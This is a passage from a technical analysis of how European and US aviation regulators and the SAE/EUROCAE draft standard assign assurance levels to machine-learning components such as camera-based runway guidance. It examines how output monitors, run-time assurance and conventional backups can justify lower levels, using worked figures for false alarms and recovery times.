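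The runway network's developers might have good test results but no meaningful generalisation bound. They could add a conventional program that compares the camera's landing path with a satellite-based one and blanks the display when the two differ too much. They would decide whether this protection is necessary, and how strong it must be, by considering how many objectives they had missed, any experience in service, the AI level and how critical the constituent is.

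EASA allows this relief only for gaps in learning assurance and explainability. An applicant can't use it to make up for an incomplete safety assessment or gaps in information security or ethics. For example, if the developers never analysed what happens when the display shows a false path, they can't use the comparison program to make up for the missing analysis.

The restriction exists because developers need the safety assessment before they can judge whether a safety net is strong enough. They learn from it which failures the net has to catch and how severe those failures are. They also have to assess the safety net itself. The comparison program might blank the display at a bad moment, or share a faulty runway database with the function it checks. EASA therefore wants applicants to evaluate these protections in the safety assessment and, if necessary, set requirements for their independence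 from the constituent.

It is harder to tell whether an applicant can use one monitor for two purposes. Suppose the comparison program has already justified developing the network to level C instead of B. The developers then fail to meet several level C objectives and cite the same program as their safety risk mitigation. EASA's note is confusing because it describes architectural changes as resulting from safety risk mitigation, then as additional to it. It probably means that lowering a level and compensating for missing evidence are separate claims, each needing its own justification.

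Two models at level C can replace one item at level B only if each has the assurance that level C implies. If both teams miss the same objectives, the pair no longer provides that assurance, and the developers would need some further protection. They cannot cite the pair again to compensate for the missing objectives, because they have already relied on it to justify level C. A missing objective matters less for a model beside a conventional level A channel, provided that channel can prevent the failure condition by itself.

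### What the 2025 proposal changes

Since Issue 02, EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA says the notice sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of any particular technology, and as new rather than adapted from existing regulations.

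Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about European drone rules, the specifications cover only AI Levels 1 and 2. They exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. For the remaining systems, applicants grade hazards from H1 (fatalities) to H5 (no impact) and assign assurance levels from AL 2 to AL 6.

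If this account is accurate, the proposal would be stricter than Issue 02 for automatic landing. Issue 02 leaves limited room for a level C network alongside a conventional level A channel. An exclusion based on what the system's failure could cause would rule out that arrangement, because a second channel makes a crash less likely but not less severe.

The proposal does not establish that EASA is now prepared to accept level B for guidance that the pilot follows. Its range starts at AL 2, which in Issue 02 is equivalent to level B on aircraft. However, the scale in Issue 02 ends at AL 5, while the one that 120magl describes continues to AL 6, so the same number may not mean the same level in both. The range may also start at AL 2 only because the proposal leaves out catastrophic failures, for which an applicant would need AL 1.

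120magl mentions no rule about reducing levels inside a constituent, so it gives no reason to think EASA has dropped the ban. A manufacturer planning a product now would be safer assuming the ban still applies.

### Proposed Issue 03 and credit for a net safety benefit

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and emphasised its wider scope in the announcement. The new issue covers Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge). The announcement does not mention the ceiling on assurance levels or the ban on reducing them.

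*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post, describes a possible change to both. According to the post, EASA proposes to give credit for a "net safety benefit". An applicant who shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall could have the assurance level reduced by one. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take a system below a fixed minimum level. A special board within EASA would decide each case.

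This description is second-hand, and EASA's own summaries neither confirm nor contradict it. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA wrote that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit, including improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. It also wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". An official could cite the first statement to support such a credit and the second to oppose it.

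The credit would matter most for a single model that gives guidance the pilot follows. Such a model needs level B, which Issue 02 excludes. With a reduction of one level, it would need C, which Issue 02 accepts, so the manufacturer would not need a second channel. This assumes that EASA would keep the ceiling at C and apply it after the reduction. Automatic landing would not benefit, because its worst failure is catastrophic. A model that only gives advice might drop from C to D, depending on the minimum.

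The argument for the credit is that regulators count the harm a system could do and ignore the harm it could prevent. In Issue 02, EASA asks that a system using AI be no riskier than an equivalent conventional one. But many small airfields have no conventional system to compare it with, and pilots there rely on looking out of the window.

Suppose, using invented figures, that pilots make ten million approaches to such airfields, and that ten end in a crash because the pilot misjudged the descent. A camera system would prevent five of these crashes and cause one new crash by showing a false path, reducing the total to six. If developing the network to the higher level required by the stricter rule costs so much that nobody sells the system, the total stays at ten, four more than with the system.

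The objection is that preventing five crashes does not make the false path any rarer. When engineers lower an assurance level because of architecture, another channel can catch the model's error, but when they lower it because of a benefit elsewhere, they do less to prevent the error and nothing catches it. A pilot who would have landed safely by eye but follows a false path into the ground does not benefit from the crashes the system prevented for others.

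The benefit also depends on the error rate that development assurance is supposed to keep low. If less careful development raised the number of crashes caused by false paths from one to six, the total would be eleven, and the system would do more harm than good. Nobody can calculate whether dropping one assurance level would have that effect because, according to EASA, the levels do not correspond directly to failure probabilities.

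The credit is easier to defend if the applicant can estimate the harm without relying on the checks that the credit would remove. In the example, the system is beneficial if it causes fewer than five crashes per ten million approaches. To show this with 95% confidence from experience alone, the applicant would need about six million approaches without the system causing a crash. That is far more than a company could fly before approval, though a large fleet might eventually reach it.

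*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to collect real data. If the crew cannot see its output, engineers can count false paths without endangering anyone. But they cannot measure how often pilots would avoid a crash because of the display, or how often they would stop checking it against the view outside, and the net benefit depends on both.

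## What the SAE and EUROCAE draft standard allows

If EASA accepts level C for a network, the manufacturer needs a method to reach it. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard that sets out such a method, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft on 2 October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). The fullest public account is the presentation of Draft 7 that SAE International and EUROCAE gave to the FAA in August 2025. They warned that the content might change.

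### What Draft 7 covers

Draft 7 applies to aircraft, with or without a crew, and to ground equipment for air traffic management. It covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. Applicants still carry out an FHA, and cannot use the standard if it leads to a level stricter than IDAL C on aircraft, or than AL 3 or SWAL 2 in air traffic management. Within those limits, the effect on safety determines which objectives they must meet and what evidence they must produce.

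The committee describes the limits as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for three aerospace manufacturers, report that the committee's members have not agreed on any guidance for level A or B. This may be partly because the tests that separate the upper levels of DO-178C reveal little about a neural network. They measure how thoroughly developers have exercised the code, but every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

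Despite the limit, a manufacturer whose component needs level B can propose another method, but EASA does not yet accept that level.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the development process as a W, or two Vs. In the first V, developers write requirements for the ML constituent, prepare the data, then train and verify the model. In the second, they turn the model into software or hardware under DO-178C or DO-254 and test it on the equipment that will fly. Between the two, they must confirm that the model performs as well on the avionics as on the training computers. They cannot confirm this by checking each item separately, because performance depends on how the assembled system or program behaves.

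### Whether the limit applies before or after the architecture

Under the committee's wording, applicants cannot use the standard if the outcome of the FHA is higher than IDAL C. But an FHA produces severity classes, and engineers assign IDALs later, once they have an architecture, so the wording leaves open how the limit applies.

If the pilot follows the runway guidance, a false path is Hazardous and the starting level is B. If scope depends on severity alone, the network is out of scope regardless of the surrounding architecture. If scope depends on the assigned IDAL, a level C network paired with an independent conventional channel at level B is in scope.

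The assigned IDAL is the more likely test. An IDAL is the level of an item, and the committee says its draft leaves the system-level standards unchanged, including their rules for lowering levels. The committee also calls the constituent the "transition point" between conventional safety work and machine learning development, which suggests that system engineers set the level and then assign it to the constituent.

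On this reading, all the options in ARP4761A remain available, and Draft 7 adds no new way to earn a lower level. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the safety assessment stays largely the same, but that machine learning requires "specific interpretations and additional considerations". One of those considerations could restrict the credit for a monitor without any change to ARP4761A, although the committee's presentation mentions no such restriction.

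The limit is also less strict for small aircraft. For large aeroplanes, the starting level is A for a Catastrophic failure and B for a Hazardous one. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), many small general aviation aircraft may need only level C even for a Catastrophic failure, because the level depends on the category of aircraft as well as on severity. In such an aircraft, a network without a monitor or backup might fall within the scope of Draft 7 even though its errors could kill everyone aboard. Daedalean tested its landing system on a light aircraft, so the system may need less protection from monitors or backups than its severity class suggests.

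### Constituents larger and smaller than an item

Draft 7 has two categories of ML constituent. A category 1 constituent contains items. For the runway system, these might be a program that crops the images, a program that runs the network, and the processor that both programs run on. A category 2 constituent is part of a single item, such as a network embedded in a larger program. Developers could easily build a network as small as ADIMA's into an avionics program this way.

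The category matters because assurance levels apply to items. If the developers add a check that rejects impossible glide paths, they might put it in the same program as the network, in another item of the same constituent, or outside the constituent.

| Location of the check | Category 1: container of items | Category 2: part of one item |
|---|---|---|
| Same item as the network | No reduction in IDAL | No reduction in IDAL |
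| Another item in the same constituent | Possible under ARP4761A, forbidden by EASA | Cannot arise |
| A separate item outside the constituent | Possible if independent | Possible if independent |

In category 2, the network and the conventional code around it share one IDAL. A check in that code may catch many errors, but a coding mistake in the program could disable both the check and the network, so they do not count as two members of a functional failure set. The developers also cannot raise the check to level A and leave the network at C, because the whole program would then need level A, which is above the limit. They have to move the check into a separate item and show that it was developed independently.

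Category 1 is less clear. Its items already have separate IDALs, so the ordinary rules would allow the trade that EASA forbids, with a check at level C and a network at level E. The committee's presentation contains no such ban, but it defines the constituent as a single entity for assurance, which may mean that everything inside it has the same level.

Category 2 also exposes a gap in EASA's rule. EASA defines a constituent as a collection of items and forbids reductions for items within it. A category 2 constituent contains no complete item, so a manufacturer could argue that the ban does not apply to the surrounding program. EASA would probably respond by defining the constituent to include the whole program.

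Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret EASA's ban as meaning that a learned component gets no reduction "simply because" it is a subset of a larger system. Like the narrow reading of Issue 02, this would still allow a reduction based on an independent channel outside the constituent. But the interpretation comes from people in industry, and EASA is not bound by it.

### Where Draft 7 and Issue 02 differ

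| | Draft 7 | EASA's Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest level on aircraft, supervised learning | IDAL C | IDAL C |
| Highest level in air traffic management, supervised learning | SWAL 2 or AL 3 | SWAL 3 or AL 4 |
| Unsupervised learning | Not covered | Up to IDAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5 |
| Human factors and information security | Not covered in the first issue | Covered |

In air traffic management, the committee allows the equivalents of level C on aircraft, whereas EASA's limit is one level lower. If a system that transcribes controllers' speech needed SWAL 2, its developer could follow all of Draft 7 and EASA would still initially refuse the system.

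Draft 7 is narrower in other respects. It provides no guidance for developing unsupervised models, even at level D. A developer who met all its objectives would still have to give EASA evidence on human factors and security. EUROCAE lists separate reports on both subjects as drafts.

### The FAA's position

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the roadmap sets out principles and leaves detailed certification rules for later. The FAA wants to use existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, start with low-criticality uses such as level D advice, and expand as confidence grows. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the FAA's warning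 that learning systems "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" and may need new regulations.

The FAA has tried this approach on a product from Collins Aerospace, which employs one of the paper's authors. The product recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot always makes the decision, and the function is at level D. Collins described the network, its ODD, training data and test results in a white paper. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new certification questions for a particular project.

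The network was not given a lower assurance level for being only one part of a larger piece of software. The case is a weak precedent on level reduction because only level E is below level D, so Collins had little to gain from a reduction, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not describe any independent monitor that could have supported a claim for one. The case does not indicate how the FAA would treat a level C network with a conventional channel beside it.

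The FAA also has a more basic concern about the committee's draft, which is that it concentrates on how developers work and too little on the model they produce. It expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- **Precision:** how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data.
- **Behaviour:** what the model does inside its ODD and outside it.
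- **Expected error:** a statistical measure of its error in use.
- **Confidence:** a statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Data completeness:** whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning goes further and states that assurance "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". This is compatible with the roadmap if the FAA keeps the existing safety assessment and changes only the evidence it expects about the model.

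This approach could make a lower level less valuable. Under DO-178C, moving a program from level C to level D removes 36 objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues give no similar scale for the six characteristics. If the FAA wanted evidence on all six at every level, a monitor would save the developer little of that work. The monitor would mainly help by letting the system tolerate a larger expected error.

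### Two regulatory approaches and one standard

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". EASA wrote general guidance before approving products, whereas the FAA is working through individual products and expects broader standards to follow. Manufacturers fear having to certify the same component twice, which could make the component too expensive to be worth building.

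The paper mainly recommends finishing the joint standard and having both regulators recognise it, as they did with DO-178C. It also recommends running joint pilot projects, clarifying interim guidance and making more use of the existing US–EU safety agreement, so that each authority can accept the other's findings. AIA, the trade association of US aerospace manufacturers, similarly wants regulators to use industry standards wherever possible.

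The two labels exaggerate the difference between EASA and the FAA. EASA already handles individual applications through Certification Review Items, and the FAA's roadmap relies on industry standards. But both regulators could recognise the shared standard and still disagree about whether a particular monitor justifies a lower assurance level, because Draft 7 leaves that question to ARP4754B and ARP4761A. EASA could reject the lower level because of where the monitor is, while the FAA could accept it and still ask for the same evidence about the model.

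EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to cover both aircraft and air traffic management, deals with the whole development of the constituent, and reflects a wide range of industry practice, based on several use cases. EASA's main concern is timing. It has based its rulemaking on Issue 02, according to the task's terms of reference, and its 2025 proposal already refers to the draft of ED-324. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA's second proposal would follow in 2026.

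The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, so the FAA was not consulting on a policy to recognise the standard.

### Drafts, ballots and delays

The committee was working on draft 5B in December 2023, according to SAE Update (2024). SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then consulted the public from 1 August to mid-September. EUROCAE reports strong agreement on the technical content since then, but changes made in response to the comments could affect anything known from Draft 7, including the limits. SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026 and does not appear to have announced a result.

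| Document | Target in August 2025 | Target in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | June 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Use cases (AIR6994 at SAE) | Second quarter of 2026 | 30 June 2027 |

The newer targets come from EUROCAE's *WG-114* page. They probably mean "by the end of the period", since the same page dates the committee's taxonomy 31 December 2024, although SAE issued its edition on 12 December. EUROCAE's annual report, which came between the older and newer targets, gave the third quarter of 2026 for the standard.

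Engineers are meanwhile working from an older draft. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), published in August, cites the version from the 2025 consultation. The committee's two finished documents, the statement of concerns and the taxonomy, cannot replace the draft standard. SAE International says the taxonomy, *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), is not intended to provide guidance, objectives or safety considerations.

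The use cases are meant to show how to apply the standard to different products. One with a monitor outside the constituent would help establish whether the limit applies before or after the architecture is taken into account. On the current schedule, applicants will see the first use cases about six months after they get the standard.

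## Monitors and conventional backups around a learned component

A learned component can have a lower assurance level than its function only if something else prevents an accident when the component is wrong. Engineers often call that protection "the monitor", but it can include parts with different jobs. In a camera system that lands an aircraft automatically, for example, one program might check that the image is bright enough for the neural network to use, and another might check that the network's landing path agrees with the aircraft's position from satellite navigation. If either check fails, a conventional autopilot might climb away from the runway.

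The brightness check is an input monitor, the comparison with the satellite position is an output monitor, and the climb is a fallback function. All three make the aircraft safer, but the input monitor barely supports the argument that the network can have a lower assurance level.

### Checking what goes into the network

An input monitor compares incoming data with the operational design domain (ODD). If an image is too dark, for example, the monitor marks the network's output as invalid, and the system withdraws its guidance or hands over to another function.

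EASA asks for this kind of protection in SA-01-3, the part of its concept paper on data outside the expected conditions. It expects applicants to need one or more of these measures:

- monitoring that detects when data are outside the constituent's ODD or the system's operational domain
- functions that let the constituent keep working as intended outside its ODD
- functions that let the whole system operate safely outside its operational domain.

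Glare can make an image useless to the landing network even when the flight is within the operational domain. Conventional software in the constituent might then extrapolate from the last good position for a few seconds. At night, Daedalean's landing system is outside its operational domain and cannot do its job, so EASA expects an alert and a procedure for the crew. Daedalean's system disables its outputs when it detects unfamiliar data or estimates high uncertainty.

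EASA considers the monitoring fairly easy when the input is a few numbers and much harder when it is an image. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and Cima and colleagues point out that real photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images, one that is difficult to describe. Developers can measure simple properties such as brightness, contrast and the amount of texture. They have to be careful about where in the processing they measure them, because software that brightens a dark image can bring it into the permitted range without restoring the missing detail.

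Developers can also train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training images. But an autoencoder learns from unlabelled data, and EASA limits such models to level D.

That limit matters because the input monitor needs the same assurance level as the function. The network's assurance applies only inside the ODD, so outside it the monitor is the only assessed protection. For guidance that the pilot follows, a false path is Hazardous, so the monitor needs level B. Conventional brightness and contrast checks could reach that level, but an autoencoder could not.

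The network also needs level B. It will sometimes misplace the runway in an ordinary image, which the monitor will correctly classify as inside the ODD. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) calls such inputs "surprises" and describes monitors for them as difficult to specify and build. For these errors the network is the only member of its functional failure set, so an input monitor alone does not justify assigning it a lower level.

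### Checking the answer

An output monitor checks what the network produces. The simplest version rejects physically impossible answers, such as a runway position that jumps 200 metres sideways between two images. It would not catch a plausible path that leads to a field instead of the runway. To catch that error, the monitor needs a second source of information, such as a satellite position and a database of runways.

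When the monitor detects too large a difference, it operates a switch that disconnects the network's guidance, so the pilot loses the guidance instead of receiving a false path.

The monitor and the switch carry the high level. In the usual arrangement for a catastrophic condition, Fenn and colleagues put the monitor at level A and the function it watches at level C. For a learned function they attach several conditions:

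- The network has at least level C, and nobody has already used the architecture to lower its level elsewhere in the design.
- The monitor correctly detects every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the network can make the monitor fail.

Fenn and colleagues think separating the two parts could satisfy the last condition, but they doubt whether the others are feasible for machine learning. Their requirement for complete detection is easier to meet if it covers only dangerous errors. For example, a monitor does not need to catch a network error that puts the path two feet too high. The difficulty is showing that the monitor will not accept any dangerous error.

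The monitor also must not depend on the network's data preprocessing. If a program crops the wrong part of the image and sends it to both the network and the monitor, their outputs may match even though both describe the wrong piece of ground. But if the monitor gets its own raw data, its results can arrive at a different time from the network's, so engineers must keep the two synchronised.

### Taking over

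Aircraft designers have long used backups that start when the main function fails. In the simplest form, the main function has to detect its own failure and switch itself off. Fenn and colleagues consider this harder for a learned function than for conventional software, so they combine the backup with a separate monitor. When the monitor detects an error, a switch disconnects the learned function and the backup takes control.

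The backup does not have to perform the network's function. To protect an automatic landing, it only has to make the aircraft climb away, which a conventional autopilot can do without finding the runway. For taxiing, the backup may only have to apply the brakes.

The assurance levels depend on how this protection can fail. A wrong landing path causes a crash if the monitor misses it, the switch sticks or the climb function does not work. The network therefore forms a separate failure set with each of those three parts. If the network is at level C, all three need level A, so the manufacturer has to pay for level A development of the whole chain rather than of one small program.

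The table assumes that the conventional parts are independent and cover every dangerous error. It uses the illustrative severity classes for runway guidance and the options for assigning levels.

| Protection added to the network | Network's lowest level: guidance the pilot follows | Network's lowest level: automatic landing |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitor only | B, which EASA does not accept | A, which EASA does not accept |
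| Output monitor that withdraws the guidance | C | A, because nothing is left to fly the aircraft |
| Output monitor and conventional takeover | D | C |

Withdrawing the guidance still causes a loss of guidance classified as Major, so the network stays at level C. If conventional guidance continues, the network's error causes neither a false path nor a loss of guidance. But this requires a level B system that can guide the pilot to the runway by itself, so the network has to offer some other benefit, such as greater precision.

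A backup can even contain a neural network. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey by control engineers, describes a method in which an untrusted planner proposes escape routes and a trusted monitor checks each one. If the planner fails to find a new safe route, the aircraft follows the last route that passed. Checking a route is usually easier than finding one, but the monitor still needs data on where the obstacles are.

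### Stopping a taxiing aircraft

Taxiing offers the simplest backup, and Cima and colleagues describe a design published by Cofer and colleagues in 2020 that uses it. A neural network finds the centreline and steers the aircraft along it. The system can stop the aircraft for any of the following reasons:

- GPS and inertial navigation show that it has strayed too far.
- A conventional vision program disagrees significantly with the network about the centreline.
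- An autoencoder finds the images unfamiliar.

Cofer and colleagues did not trust the autoencoder to enforce safety, so the conventional checks had to enforce it. Even when an aircraft can brake, the safe state depends on where it is. Cima and colleagues note that a stationary aircraft may be in danger on a runway, and that needless stops would annoy airlines and air traffic control.

Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, which EASA included in its 2024 concept paper, relies on the crew instead. The system listens to the controller's clearance, reads it back without the crew's prior approval, and plans a route, which the crew must confirm. It then steers, brakes and controls thrust, using a laser scanner to detect obstacles. Boeing planned to add cameras to classify them. The pilots watch throughout and can take over at any time.

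In this design the crew both monitor the output and act as the backup. At 30 knots, the usual maximum for taxiing, the aircraft covers about 15 metres a second. If the pilots need three seconds to notice an error and brake, the aircraft will travel about 46 metres before it begins to slow. Whether they brake soon enough depends on what is ahead of the aircraft. EASA published no severity classes, assurance levels or performance figures for this case, so it is not a precedent for using crew supervision to justify a lower assurance level.

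### Alone and in time

A conventional component justifies a lower assurance level for the network only if it can prevent the failure condition by itself and in time.

A light aircraft normally descends at 6 feet per second. The network shows a false path, and the aircraft starts to descend at 12 feet per second. The monitor reacts when the aircraft is 60 feet below the correct path.

1. The gap grows by 6 feet per second, so the monitor reacts after 10 seconds. The aircraft has descended 120 feet.
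2. Confirming the error and switching takes 2 seconds, which costs another 24 feet.
3. The autopilot needs 40 feet to stop the descent.

The recovery uses 184 feet in total. If the error begins at 300 feet, the aircraft levels off at 116 feet. If it begins at 150 feet, the aircraft is 6 feet above the ground when the autopilot takes over. The monitor and the autopilot both work as designed, but they cannot prevent the accident if the error begins below 184 feet, so the network again needs the full assurance level there.

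The manufacturer could set the monitor to react at 20 feet, which would reduce the total to 104 feet. But ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by 20 feet vertically, so the monitor would often reject a correct path.

The standards organisation ASTM gives a procedure for this problem in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269. The approach, which ASTM calls run-time assurance, surrounds the untrusted "complex function" with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks and conditions data for the other parts.

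Designers define the limits within which the aircraft is safe, then set the monitor's threshold far enough inside them to leave time for recovery. They also calculate the system's coverage:

coverage = (conditions in which some monitor works) ∩ (conditions in which some recovery function works)

The symbol ∩ means both conditions must hold. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay, from the sensor to the end of the recovery, and to use the system only within its coverage. In the hypothetical landing, the pilot or another system would have to take over from the network by 184 feet.

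Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built the question of time into the monitor itself. Their computer repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state *x* and calculates a margin:

margin(*x*) = the smaller of (the least safety margin during the manoeuvre) and (the margin at its end)

A positive margin means the aircraft could still recover. As the margin shrinks, the system blends more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, until the backup has full control.

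They tested this on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base. In fourteen scenarios over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and permitted area, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. Fourteen successes in random trials would only rule out a failure rate above about 19%, but here the pilot was trying to cause violations, and a mathematical proof supports the method as long as the model of the aircraft is accurate.

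In those flights the system supervised a human, as did an older system that prevents F-16s from flying into the ground. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the older system also contains no machine learning. Both are good evidence that a conventional program can restrain a pilot or controller without modeling how that pilot or controller makes decisions, when the limit is an altitude or a boundary on a map. They are weaker evidence for landing guidance, because a minimum altitude would prevent every landing and the monitor has to distinguish the runway from the field in front of it.

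### How F3269 fits the assurance levels

In the 2021 revision of F3269, the protective parts are meant to provide all of the assurance. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains that if the function needs level A, so do the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. The complex function may have no recognised development assurance. ASTM presents this as a way to use car components, or software whose source code is unavailable, and to update the complex function after approval with less new certification work.

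The options for assigning levels on large aeroplanes are stricter, because they require at least level C for a catastrophic condition however good the monitor is. A network inside an F3269 design, and each retrained version of it, would therefore still have to meet EASA's level C objectives, which removes much of the promised saving. Cima and colleagues also note that EASA did not recognise the 2017 edition of F3269 as an acceptable means of compliance. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active.

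Part of the difference arises because ASTM wrote the standard mainly for drones, though it says that parts may apply to crewed aircraft. One example from Nagarajan and colleagues is a German cargo drone that flies over unpopulated land. If it leaves its permitted area, the system terminates the flight before the drone reaches people. Terminating the flight is a reasonable recovery function for a cargo drone, but an aircraft with passengers needs one that keeps it flying.

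ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to compensate for a poor complex function, and the arithmetic of alarms is a good reason not to.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a runway network gives dangerously wrong guidance in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, and an output monitor misses one in ten of those errors. The pilot then receives undetected wrong guidance in

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000 approaches.

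If each flight lasts an hour and includes one approach, this is ten times the limit for a Major condition and a thousand times the limit for a Hazardous one.

The monitor will also reject some correct guidance. A stricter threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms, as in these invented figures for a million approaches.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the monitor misses | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
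| Correct approaches it rejects | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20 |
| Undetected errors | 100 | 10 |
| Detected errors | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 49,950 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 2% |

The strict threshold just meets the limit for a Major condition, which would be enough for advice in good visibility. But the pilot would lose the guidance in about one approach in twenty, nearly always because of a false alarm. Pilots may then start to ignore the alarm or leave the system off.

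False alarms can also break a safety limit. Total loss of guidance that the pilot follows is classified as Major, so the limit is about 10 losses in a million flights. With the loose threshold, there would be 5,895. Eliminating the false alarms would not solve the problem, because the 900 real errors alone are 90 times the limit. Either the network has to be wrong less often or something else has to provide guidance after the alarm.

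Suppose a conventional backup is unavailable in 1 of every 1,000 cases that need it. The loose threshold would result in about 6 total losses per million flights, which is within the limit, and the strict threshold in about 51, which exceeds it. So even with a good backup, the number of false alarms affects whether the design is acceptable.

The existing rules for fail-passive automatic landing are less strict, allowing one loss of automatic control below the decision height per 1,000 approaches. If every alarm came below that height, the 900 real errors would use up most of this allowance, and the monitor could reject only about 1 in 10,000 correct approaches.

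All these figures are based on a constant miss rate of one in ten. A monitor that uses the same camera as the network may fail in the same glare. In the earlier error profile for a runway network, approaches under a low sun accounted for almost three-quarters of the errors. A monitor that caught all the other errors but none of those would miss nearly three in four.

Testing can't easily establish that a monitor is good enough, either. For a Hazardous condition, the monitor must miss no more than 1 in 10,000 of the network's errors. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to see it catch about 30,000 errors without missing any. If the network makes one error in 1,000 approaches, collecting that many would take 30 million approaches, as many as it would take to test the network and monitor as a single unit. Engineers could go faster by inserting artificial errors, but only if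 those resemble the network's real ones.

A conventional monitor avoids this problem because its developers can analyse its behaviour. If it is required to reject every path more than 60 feet from the satellite-based one, they can verify that it does so for all paths, including ones the network has never produced. The remaining uncertainty is in the satellite position, the database and the time available. The ability to verify the monitor in this way is the main practical reason for making it conventional, and developers lose that ability if the monitor is another trained model.

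### A network with a complete answer key

For neural versions of ACAS Xu, the drone collision avoidance system, developers already have a table of correct outputs, and they store a correction for every entry where the network's output differs. In flight, the system uses the stored correction if there is one and the network's output otherwise. Researchers call the stored corrections a safety net.

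*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) applied EASA's guidance to an open-source system of this family, with separate ODDs for the vertical and horizontal avoidance networks. Each encounter is described by a few quantities, such as distances and speeds, so monitoring the inputs takes little more than checking that each value is within its range.

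The safety net protects strongly against training errors, but it does not work like an output monitor, because developers compare the network with the table before the flight. If a programming mistake made the aircraft's computer calculate a different answer from the one developers checked, in a case without a stored correction, nothing on board would detect it. The program that runs the network is therefore still the only member of its failure set for that kind of mistake, and the safety net does not seem to justify a lower assurance level for it. Carrying the full table and comparing every answer in flight would solve this, but the network was meant to avoid carrying the table.

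### When only the network can do the task

Daedalean's traffic detector is harder to protect. It looks for other aircraft in camera images, and Cima and colleagues show a helicopter that occupies a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image. If the network detects no aircraft, a conventional program has no simple rule for checking whether the sky is empty.

EASA and Daedalean carried out the study jointly in 2020 and 2021. Its hazard assessment shows how much even a monitor that never missed an error could achieve. These are the most severe hazard classes it gives.

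| Failure condition | Advice to a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong detection, unnoticed | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong detection, noticed | Minor | Hazardous |
| Total loss, unannounced | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Total loss, announced | Minor | Hazardous |

A perfect monitor reduces the severity by two classes when a pilot is on board, because a warned pilot looks out of the window for other aircraft. In the autonomous aircraft, it reduces the severity by only one class. The monitor detects that the detector is not working, but another aircraft may still be approaching, and no manoeuvre is certain to be safe when its position is unknown. The remaining Hazardous condition would require level B, which EASA does not accept for the network.

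Cima and colleagues use such cases to argue against relying on monitors in general. A monitor may need to be as complex as the system it checks in order to recognise danger. If so, they say, developers would probably get a more reliable result by putting that complexity into the main system. Switching between functions can also add hazards, and even a monitor that detects every error does not make the network work correctly more often.

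They propose to assign a high assurance level to the network, the conventional tracking software and the input monitor as a unit. Under this proposal, an F3269 design around the unit could not reduce that level, though they leave open whether future work might allow some credit for such a design. Daedalean kept the fault tree and its assigned levels confidential, so the study gives no worked example of how high the unit's level would be.

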